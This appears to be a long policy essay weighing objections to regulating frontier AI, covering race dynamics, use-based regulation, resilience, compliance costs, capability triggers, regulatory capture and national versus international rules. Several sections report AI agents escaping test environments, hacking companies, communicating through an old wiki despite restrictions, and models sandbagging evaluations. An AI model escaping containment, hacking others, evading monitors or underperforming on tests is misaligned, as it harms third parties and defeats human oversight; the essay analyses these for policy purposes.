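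Some at RAND want countries to protect their own AI projects instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects while each makes its own harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilient AI infrastructure to discourage attacks. This approach contradicts MAIM, under which countries should not harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. It could also make a treaty harder to verify, because Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which inspectors would then have to find.

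### A race with no winner

Supporters of an agreement answer the objection more directly by arguing that no country wins by being first to build a system nobody can control. *Against racing to AGI* makes this case from self-interest, arguing that AI can't give a country lasting dominance unless someone in that country stays in control of it. Trump assumes that the winner will be able to deal with the risks, while supporters of an agreement think it might well not be able to, and that more time would improve the odds.

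Even if that is true, it doesn't justify one country slowing down alone. If China would build an uncontrollable system anyway, an American pause would only change who built it and perhaps when. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. It argues that no rival is certain to race, and that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to. The danger of losing control is therefore mainly an argument for a joint slowdown.

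The choice also depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose that racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and an agreement cuts this to 10%, but that the United States has an 80% chance of finishing ahead in a race and only 50% under the agreement. If a safe American lead is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, the agreement is better for the United States as long as it values a safe Chinese lead at more than about 0.35. An American who considers a safe Chinese lead almost as bad as a catastrophe should still prefer to race.

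When the risks are lower, the same calculation favours racing much more. If racing carries a 5% risk and the agreement cuts it to 2%, the United States should sign only if it values a safe Chinese lead at more than 0.9, which would mean it hardly cares who wins.

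## Is it too early to regulate, or the wrong thing to regulate?

Any calculation of this kind needs a figure for the risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows how to measure that risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject such figures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). There are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so the estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more.

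People draw different conclusions from this ignorance. Some want governments to study the risks before writing rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should mostly regulate how people use AI rather than how it is developed. Others oppose strict rules because of what they would cost. An answer to one of these objections may not answer another. Proving that AI is dangerous, for example, wouldn't show that requiring a licence would make it safer or be worth the delay.

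### Research before rules

Hibbard's 2003 proposal shows how an early rule can go wrong. He proposed restricting learning machines above a certain computing speed, and a single H100 chip now roughly reaches that speed. A country that had passed his rule would now be treating one chip as a potential superintelligence.

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) proposes a cycle in which researchers would identify risks, lawmakers would act on the findings, and the new laws would fund research into whatever is still unclear. His example is car safety, where American insurers and governments collect accident reports, engineers use them to design crash tests, and regulators use the results to update safety standards. For decades before insurers paid for such tests, lawmakers relied on accident reports that often didn't show what caused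 the crash.

Frazier argues that this research needs money, experts and independence, and that a national body would probably lack all three. A US task force had proposed a national AI research facility that would cost $2.6 billion to set up and almost $1 billion a year to run, but the facility was partly meant to maintain "American dominance" in AI. He considers a shared laboratory like CERN unlikely to work and prefers a body like the IPCC. But the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each assessment, depends on volunteers, and lost nearly half its annual operating budget in 2017 when the United States withdrew $2 million. A body for AI would have to report much more often and probably pay its experts.

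Governments have since created something similar. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has issued its first findings in its *Preliminary Report*, and Bengio and colleagues have published two assessments. Frazier's argument was therefore a better reason to wait in 2024 than it is now.

Frazier's car example also suggests that some rules have to come before the research. Engineers could design good crash tests because they had accident reports. AI developers know which safety problems arose in training and how their models did on internal tests, but much of this never reaches outsiders, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Researchers can't study what companies keep secret, so a law requiring companies to report accidents would help reduce ignorance. Frazier's strong objection to detailed safety standards therefore has little force against reporting rules.

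### How long can governments wait?

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of timing an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, but a major law usually takes years to draft, pass and put into practice.

The dilemma doesn't by itself favour acting, since either choice could be a mistake. It matters which mistake people can correct. A legislature can repeal a bad law or give it an expiry date, but nobody can recall an open-weight model or undo a pandemic. The dilemma is therefore a good argument against waiting for proof of an irreversible harm, but a poor one against waiting to regulate, say, software that screens job applicants, where a government could learn from the first cases and compensate the victims.

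Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations ruled out a collision. But the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and the asteroid stayed the same size. AI developers keep building more capable systems while researchers study the old ones, and some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human researchers as early as next year.

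### The case for regulating use

By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out, the word doesn't mean "mundane or predictable". Their argument runs as follows:

1. A new AI method has little effect until companies turn it into products and people change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.
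2. Organisations are slowest to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. An AI system has to prove itself in less important work first, so people should notice bad behaviour before it can do much damage.
3. A model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email could be marketing or the start of a fraud, and only the person who asked for it knows which. Safeguards inside the model will therefore either block useful work or let attackers through.
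4. The main defences should be where attacks happen. Email filters, software updates and checks on who buys dangerous biological materials all work whether or not the attacker used AI, and defenders can use AI too.
5. Limits on who may build powerful AI are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so a single flaw could affect thousands of products.

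They conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, but they also support some regulation of developers, such as transparency rules, accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson took up Kapoor and Narayanan's question of whether AI is a normal technology. He accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals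 could use it, and encryption later became the basis of online banking. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so restrictions would have to become harsher each time training got cheaper.

Their first step is convincing about the economy, but it doesn't apply to every risk. As they say, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI. An AI developer doesn't have to wait either, and Anthropic uses Claude to write most of its new code. The speed of adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI could take over AI research, the activity Amodei most wants to limit.

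### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised part of their argument since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

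They now want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how these companies are run. They also want more investment in AI control, meaning methods for containing and monitoring AI agents that may not do what people intend. They expect extra money to achieve more there than in alignment research. But they think the incidents support their view that warnings come early, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

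The admission about development does more damage than they suggest to the argument that governments should regulate use because harm comes mainly from the way people use AI. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies before any customer had used them, so a law about use would not have applied. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. According to a list of incidents in Jason Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026), Google did not disclose until September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

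In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* drew a more urgent lesson. Bengio said that the agents' actions would have been crimes if a person had committed them, and that the companies had no convincing technical solution. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the second point, at least for now, because known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

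These incidents are good evidence that companies don't reliably contain their own agents, which undercuts the claim that rules on development aim at the wrong target. They are much weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to take over, or that governments should slow it down. A rule requiring better containment might have been enough in July. Kapoor and Narayanan take comfort from early warnings, but those warnings depend on future agents being as clumsy as these. An agent better at hiding would give less warning and could do more damage.

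### How much can resilience do?

Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Against a biological attack, companies that make DNA could refuse suspicious orders, and health services could trace contacts and quarantine people. Governments could stockpile vaccines in advance and improve international rules afterwards. A hospital hit by a cyberattack could restore its records from offline backups.

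These measures work whichever country built the model, which is an advantage over controls on American developers because similar abilities soon appear in open-weight models. If controls provide only a few months' delay, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, somebody has to use that time to fix hospitals' software.

So far governments have spent little on resilience. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society from AI risks, while OpenAI's Stargate project alone involves pledges of $500 billion for computing infrastructure. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well resilience measures work against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the neglect on politics. They argue that resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation between many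 agencies, and that the US government is bad at both.

Resilience often needs regulation as well. Screening DNA orders raises a company's costs, and a customer with bad intentions will choose a company that doesn't screen. The obvious solution is to make screening compulsory. In such cases the choice is between regulating AI developers and regulating the far more numerous DNA companies, hospitals and power stations.

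Resilience is useful against loss of control up to a point. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that secure software stops a misaligned agent just as it stops a criminal, and this is probably true of agents like those of July. But people can recover only if they still control the computers, factories and public services they would need to do so. Bengio and colleagues give examples of resilience to biological, chemical and cyber attacks and to fake media, but none specific to loss of control.

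Defenders would also rely on AI to catch other AI, which could fail if the systems cooperated. Before the July attack, OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of the resilience measures they favour, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But once an open model is out, a government can only stop further releases. This makes resilience a poor substitute for limits on runaway AI research, though it is a serious alternative to controls on misuse.

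### What regulation costs

Rules that delay a model also delay any benefits it would bring. Sam Altman told Politico in October that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*).

The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their economic costs, so the best evidence comes from other fields. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in the middle of that period, about a third of the available apps disappeared and new ones arrived at half the previous rate. The researchers estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit users got from apps by about a third, not counting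 any gain in privacy.

The GDPR also hurt competition for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to drop smaller ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

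These figures probably overstate what a frontier AI law would cost, because the GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as to Google. A revenue threshold like California's protects small companies, but it can also discourage them from growing. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examined French labour rules that become much stricter at 50 employees. Companies just below the threshold innovated less, and the study's model implied that the rules reduced economy-wide innovation by more than 5%.

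Drug approval is a closer comparison for a licence. In 1992 the United States began charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, which sped up approvals. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained well over 100,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, possibly as many as 310,000, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that turned out to be unsafe. Slow licensing can kill people, but the United States got these gains by hiring more reviewers while still requiring approval.

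An unsafe drug mainly harms the people who take it, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never used it. Suppose a three-month delay costs the world $200 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would do $100 trillion in damage. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. A delay spent on testing might easily do that if the tests find a serious flaw, but a delay spent on paperwork would not.

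The evidence dilemma and the incidents of 2026 don't answer the objection about regulatory burden, because a rule against a real danger can still be too burdensome. The better answer is to design rules that impose little burden when a model is harmless. This is possible for reporting and for quick, well-staffed testing, but much harder for a general slowdown, which delays useful models along with dangerous ones.

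### Build the capacity now, bind later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate without yet restricting developers much. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. They also assume that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, that some regulation will eventually be necessary, and that a competent regulator takes a long time to build.

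They would start with reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and secure ways for allied governments to share what they learn. Governments would also hire people who can test models, and let regulators update legal definitions without waiting for a new statute. Such updates would have kept Hibbard's rule from becoming absurd. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures, although they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

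The plan is attractive because it pays off even if the danger is unlikely. If a testing agency costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion in damage from a dangerous model, it is worth building as long as the chance of such a model appearing is above 1%. People who put that chance at 5% and people who put it at 50% can therefore agree that the agency is worth building.

But even a well-staffed regulator can do little if a dangerous model appears before the legislature has given it the power to restrict anything. The legislature could pass a binding rule now that applies only when a model reaches some measured level of ability. Anthropic has suggested something similar, asking Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before "significantly more capable" models help to improve future ones, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*.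 Anthropic also delayed training its own next model by six weeks.

A rule like this answers much of the objection that we know too little to regulate, since it has no effect until there is evidence. It also limits disruption, because the wait would apply to AI research and customers might still be able to use the new model in the meantime.

### How a trigger could fail

A trigger works only if the test behind it is reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that in experiments some have deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test may not help. If a test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time by chance, two independent tests will both miss it only 4% of the time. But if the test misses it because the model is holding back, the model will probably hold back again, so both tests will miss it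 close to 20% of the time. Evaluators would do better to look at how the company trained the model and how the model behaves in everyday work.

A trigger based on training compute avoids this problem, because a model's behavior can't conceal how much compute its developer used to train it. But it would miss models that become more capable by using more compute when they answer.

The test could also come too late, as it would have in July, when the agents did their damage during an evaluation. Developers would have to test models at intervals during training and keep them securely contained during each test.

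Even when the test works, people can keep a trigger from taking effect. Someone has to decide what "significantly more capable" means, and a developer with a finished model has an incentive to argue that its model doesn't qualify. OpenAI's pledge to pause at the "critical" level was such a trigger, and only OpenAI could decide whether the July incident had set it off. A law could take that decision away from the company and put the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence does, but it would carry the same risk of delaying harmless models.

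## Could strong controls concentrate power or protect the leading companies?

Whoever decides which models are too dangerous to build or release would have a lot of power over the AI industry. Companies would try to influence those decisions, and officials might use them to reward allies. This objection is awkward for people who want binding rules first, because concentration of power is one of the dangers they want rules to prevent.

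### How the leading companies could capture the rules

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. With frontier AI, it could work like this:

1. Legislators know much less about frontier models than developers do, so they ask the leading developers what a sensible rule would look like.
2. The developers recommend the tests and audits that they already carry out.
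3. The law makes these compulsory for everyone. They cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they hurt the small one more.
4. Fewer competitors enter the market, and the regulator has to recruit its experts from the few companies that remain.

If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $500 million would spend 10%.

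American aviation has had both a useful regulator and a captured one. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for regulating AI, checks whether aircraft are safe. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes. In 40 years the Board never approved a new major carrier, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). An AI regulator that only tested models would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration, but one that controlled the pace of all frontier development would be more like the Board. It might have to decide how much compute each company could use, and the leading companies would lobby to keep their shares.

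Karpf thinks Amodei's September proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because rivals would have to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but even an honest company would tend to recommend rules that it finds easy to follow.

Karpf is also sceptical about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would be there because Anthropic agreed. If the evaluators earned a fifth of what the engineers around them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned as much, their pay would come from people with a large stake in the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. The White House Accord has a similar weakness because each company hires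 its own auditor.

Some evidence suggests that governments can make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A government could assign and pay AI auditors the same way, though it would have far fewer qualified people to choose from, and many of them already know each other.

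The state laws look more like regulatory capture that produces weak rules than capture that keeps rivals out. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wanted California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt as the national standard. The three states did pass similar laws, and New York cut its maximum fines by 90% in the process. A fine of $1 million is too small to keep rivals out of the market. But legislators also had good reasons to avoid three conflicting laws, so the similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI influenced them.

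Regulatory capture could make a catastrophe less likely. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the risk of disaster is lower with two teams than with five, so driving out competitors might make the race less reckless while giving the winner more power. Someone who worries mainly about AI takeover might accept that trade-off, but someone who worries mainly about concentration of power shouldn't.

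### Small developers and open models

A revenue threshold like California's resolves most of the objection about start-ups. It doesn't help a growing company that has just passed the threshold, although a law could phase in the duties as revenue rises.

Thresholds help less with open-weight models, because some of their developers are very large. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", create single points of failure and stop outsiders from finding flaws. They include Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, and OpenAI, which signed later, so the dispute is not simply between small companies and big ones.

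The Washington Examiner opinion article *The real AI doomsday scenario?* accuses Amodei of wanting to make open models permanently unavailable. In its reply to the July letter, Anthropic said it had never advocated banning them. But a rule can amount to a ban without mentioning open models. If a law required every developer to monitor for misuse and withdraw any model that proved dangerous, OpenAI could comply for its closed models, but nobody could comply for an open model after releasing it.

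Gao reports that in August White House advisers told companies that open-weight models would be exempt, for now, from the voluntary review of new models. This protects competition, but nobody can recall an open-weight model if releasing it proves to be a mistake. A better rule would require open and closed models to be tested for the same dangerous abilities, and would require more certainty that a model is safe before an open release. That would still favour closed developers somewhat, but I don't see how a rule could avoid this and still account for the fact that an open release can't be undone.

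### When officials choose who gets a model

A government that can restrict models could abuse that power in a few steps:

1. An official restricts a model without publishing a standard for doing so.
2. The official decides who may use it in the meantime, so government agencies and favoured companies get it early.
3. Developers learn that good relations with officials matter more than good safety evidence, and they give way on unrelated demands.
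4. Secrecy prevents courts, legislators and voters from finding out.

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that someone had got round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell who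 was right.

There were also reasons to suspect other motives for the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its own models, took concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, the treasury secretary, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. None of this shows that the order was a punishment or a favour, but a clear standard would have made both easier to rule out.

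In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos while the public still had no access to Fable. It lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. These are reasonable safety commitments, but an official with the same leverage could have asked for help with surveillance instead. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a fight with the government.

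OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, and the government approved access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent officials a list of names and got feedback, but OpenAI executives couldn't say how officials judged the names. After more testing, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

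That denial makes abuse harder to challenge, because a company can appeal a refusal but not a request it agreed to. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

In June, officials used export controls and informal requests. Congress had passed no licensing law, and that month's executive order disclaimed any mandatory licence. Opponents of licensing can reasonably cite these events as a warning, but refusing to pass a law doesn't stop officials from exercising this power. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The events support its case for such a process, although a law would also make the power easier for a worse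 administration to use.

### A secret framework

The framework that followed in August was meant to make reviews more predictable, but the White House showed it only to selected companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this largely left out smaller and open-source developers. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture. They also warned that a government with first access to new models could deny them to the public.

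The signatories disagree about how much to regulate, but they evidently agree that the rules should be public. They range from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, and include the R Street Institute, where Thierer argues against global AI rules.

Independent test results would also help outsiders judge the government's decisions, but such results have become harder to get. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House later asked staff at the centre, since renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. If the officials who restrict models also control the tests, they can withhold results that don't support their decisions.

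### Could a global ban become a global police state?

A larger fear is that an international ban would concentrate power in governments, which would need to be able to find a forbidden project anywhere. As training gets cheaper, dangerous systems can be trained on smaller computers, so governments would have to monitor more of ordinary life or let the ban weaken. They could then use the same monitoring against journalists and opponents. And if one authority controlled AI everywhere, there would be no country outside its reach to resist it.

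In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered how far controls might go if a technology let small groups destroy cities. Governments might want everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor constantly. He offered this as a thought experiment, not a recommendation. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make totalitarian rule more durable, because people would have no freer or richer country to compare it with.

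Current treaty designs would monitor chips and large data centres, not ordinary users. But better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI. Once unmonitored computers were powerful enough, a government would have to choose between a weaker ban and more intrusive monitoring, and it would already have the inspectors and legal precedent to expand monitoring.

The research ban is a more immediate threat to freedom because it applies to people and includes interviews of scientists. A researcher in the United States could challenge an abusive investigation in court, but one in China would have much less protection.

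Shared control reduces some of this danger. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would have to agree on any lasting change to the limits. Both would keep their own armies and could leave, so the arrangement is very different from a world government. Requiring both to agree protects each country from the other, but it wouldn't stop them from deciding together to keep powerful AI for themselves.

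The risk of concentrating power is greater under plans to build powerful AI than under a halt. The Multinational AGI Consortium would have a monopoly on advanced AI, and Plan A would eventually deploy millions of genius-level AIs under rules agreed on by two governments. Anyone who took over either arrangement would control extremely powerful AI, while someone who took over a halt would gain inspectors and a list of chips, which are useful for repression but much less powerful.

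### Would less regulation spread power more widely?

The usual reply is that unregulated competition concentrates power too. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that the United States never properly regulated the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing, search and app stores, and that a few companies came to dominate them. Karpf, though suspicious of Amodei, thinks an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

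Frontier AI already looks concentrated. The United States has no licensing law, yet it has only three frontier developers, mainly because training is so expensive. Recursive self-improvement could increase that concentration much faster than compliance costs would, if the first company to achieve it pulled away from everyone else. Limiting the pace of automated research might therefore spread power more widely, even if it also protected the current leaders from new competitors.

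This reply shows that doing nothing isn't the safe choice for people who fear concentrated power. Particular rules may still be unsafe, since a badly designed licence could add official favouritism to an already concentrated market.

### Safeguards against abuse

The suspension of Fable and Mythos is a useful test of the safeguards that people commonly propose.

| Safeguard | What it might have changed in June 2026 | How officials could get round it |
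|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic could have checked whether a narrow flaw justified a recall | Write criteria that happen to suit a favoured company |
| Written reasons and a fast appeal | The government would have had to show a judge its evidence | Cite national security, on which judges often defer |
| Expiry after 30 days | Nothing, since the controls lasted 18 days | Keep renewing the order |
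| Consent from an independent body | One department couldn't have acted alone | Appoint loyal people to both |

Allowing appeals would require a change in the law, because the main US export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. Judges would also have to act within days, since a model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months.

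Expiry dates work much better when someone other than the official who holds the power has to approve the renewal. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed one concerning Iran for more than 40 years. But a surveillance power that the NSA had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk lapsed in 2020 because Congress didn't renew it. A licensing law that needed a fresh vote every few years would give legislators a regular chance to correct abuses, though companies could also use each vote to lobby for its repeal.

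All these safeguards rely on people outside the government who can find out what it is doing and make it stop. They would be least reliable if officials kept much better AI for themselves than anyone else could use, because the government could then outmanoeuvre its critics and would need fewer people to carry out its orders. Years of exclusive use might create that advantage, though a few weeks of early access for testing wouldn't. Limits on dangerous AI should therefore also bind the government's own projects, including military ones, which most current rules leave out.

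## Which should come first, national rules or an international agreement?

Few governments would legally restrict their own military projects while a rival's projects remained unrestricted. Limits on companies raise the same problem, so governments have to decide whether to act alone or wait until others are willing to join them.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with domestic measures. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he calls for stronger domestic transparency about how companies train and use frontier models, and for building the capacity for verifiable international coordination. In its textbook chapter *International Governance*, the French AI safety centre CeSIA doubts that countries can regulate AI effectively on their own, because no country has a monopoly on developing it and each fears falling behind.

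### Why start at home?

National rules can pass sooner than an international agreement. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. SB 53 was in force by January 2026, whereas even the Montreal Protocol took six years from first proposal to entry into force. But American states can't sign treaties, and Congress is slower. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that regulation might not come quickly.

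National rules can also create the staff and reporting that a treaty needs. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that serious regulation will probably fall to the federal government, which can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months. The state laws are less useful for a treaty that limits compute, because they produce safety plans and incident reports rather than the list of chips that inspectors would need.

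A national law also makes a country's promises to other countries more credible. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt a promise that depended on another executive order. Congress can repeal a law too, but a new president cannot do so alone.

### Would other countries copy the rules?

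The last argument for starting with national rules is that good rules spread. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules shape behaviour outside Europe. Sometimes companies apply EU standards everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. In other cases, foreign governments pass similar laws. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the effect on companies depends on whether they can easily take their business out of the EU and whether they can cheaply make a separate product for the EU market.

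There is suggestive evidence that companies are following the EU AI Act. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU (Euronews, 2026). But foreign companies have to follow the act when they sell in Europe, so citing it doesn't show that they follow it elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American companies have responded to EU digital rules by making Europe-only versions of their products.

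Privacy law shows how differently companies can treat separate markets. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared visits to 525 popular websites from different countries. Visits from Germany and Spain produced about half as many connections to tracking companies as visits from outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country, and many others showed them mainly to Europeans.

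Few governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA, a think tank, found that Peru had passed laws resembling it and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. South Korea and Japan chose laws that emphasize innovation more and avoid some of the act's stricter requirements.

American and European rules for frontier models look alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says they probably developed together, with the same companies, researchers and campaigners advising both sides. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. Washington also influenced rules elsewhere. Most state bills still use the compute threshold from Biden's executive order, although the order has been revoked.

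Frontier models should be harder than websites to tailor to each market, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If Europe requires a test for dangerous abilities, the developer might as well use the results everywhere. But if Europe limited how fast the developer could train new models, the developer might leave the European market rather than fall behind its competitors. The Brussels effect, in which companies follow European rules worldwide, is therefore most likely to spread precautions that put developers at little disadvantage, and a Chinese company that sells mainly at home could ignore even those.

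### Why wait for an agreement?

A strict rule in one country might drive AI work to another. CeSIA cites American export controls on satellite technology in the 1990s, after which the US share of the market fell from 73% to 25% in a decade while China's capabilities grew faster. The comparison is imperfect because those controls stopped companies from selling abroad, while safety rules would change how they work at home. An AI developer would also find it hard to move its data centres.

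A national rule can reduce the total risk even if some AI projects move abroad. Suppose a country has ten projects, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A rule cuts that chance to 0.5% for projects that stay, but the chance rises to 2% for any that move abroad. If three projects move, the ten chances add up to 9.5%, slightly less than the original 10%. If four move, they add up to 11%, and the rule has made things worse.

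Governments may also weaken a rule before anyone leaves. In 2026, the EU postponed key deadlines in the AI Act, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) describes pressure on the EU from Washington and from European businesses and governments worried about growth. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic bias with one that Bullock calls more business-friendly. None of these rules limited how fast companies could develop frontier AI, and a rule that did would probably face much more pressure.

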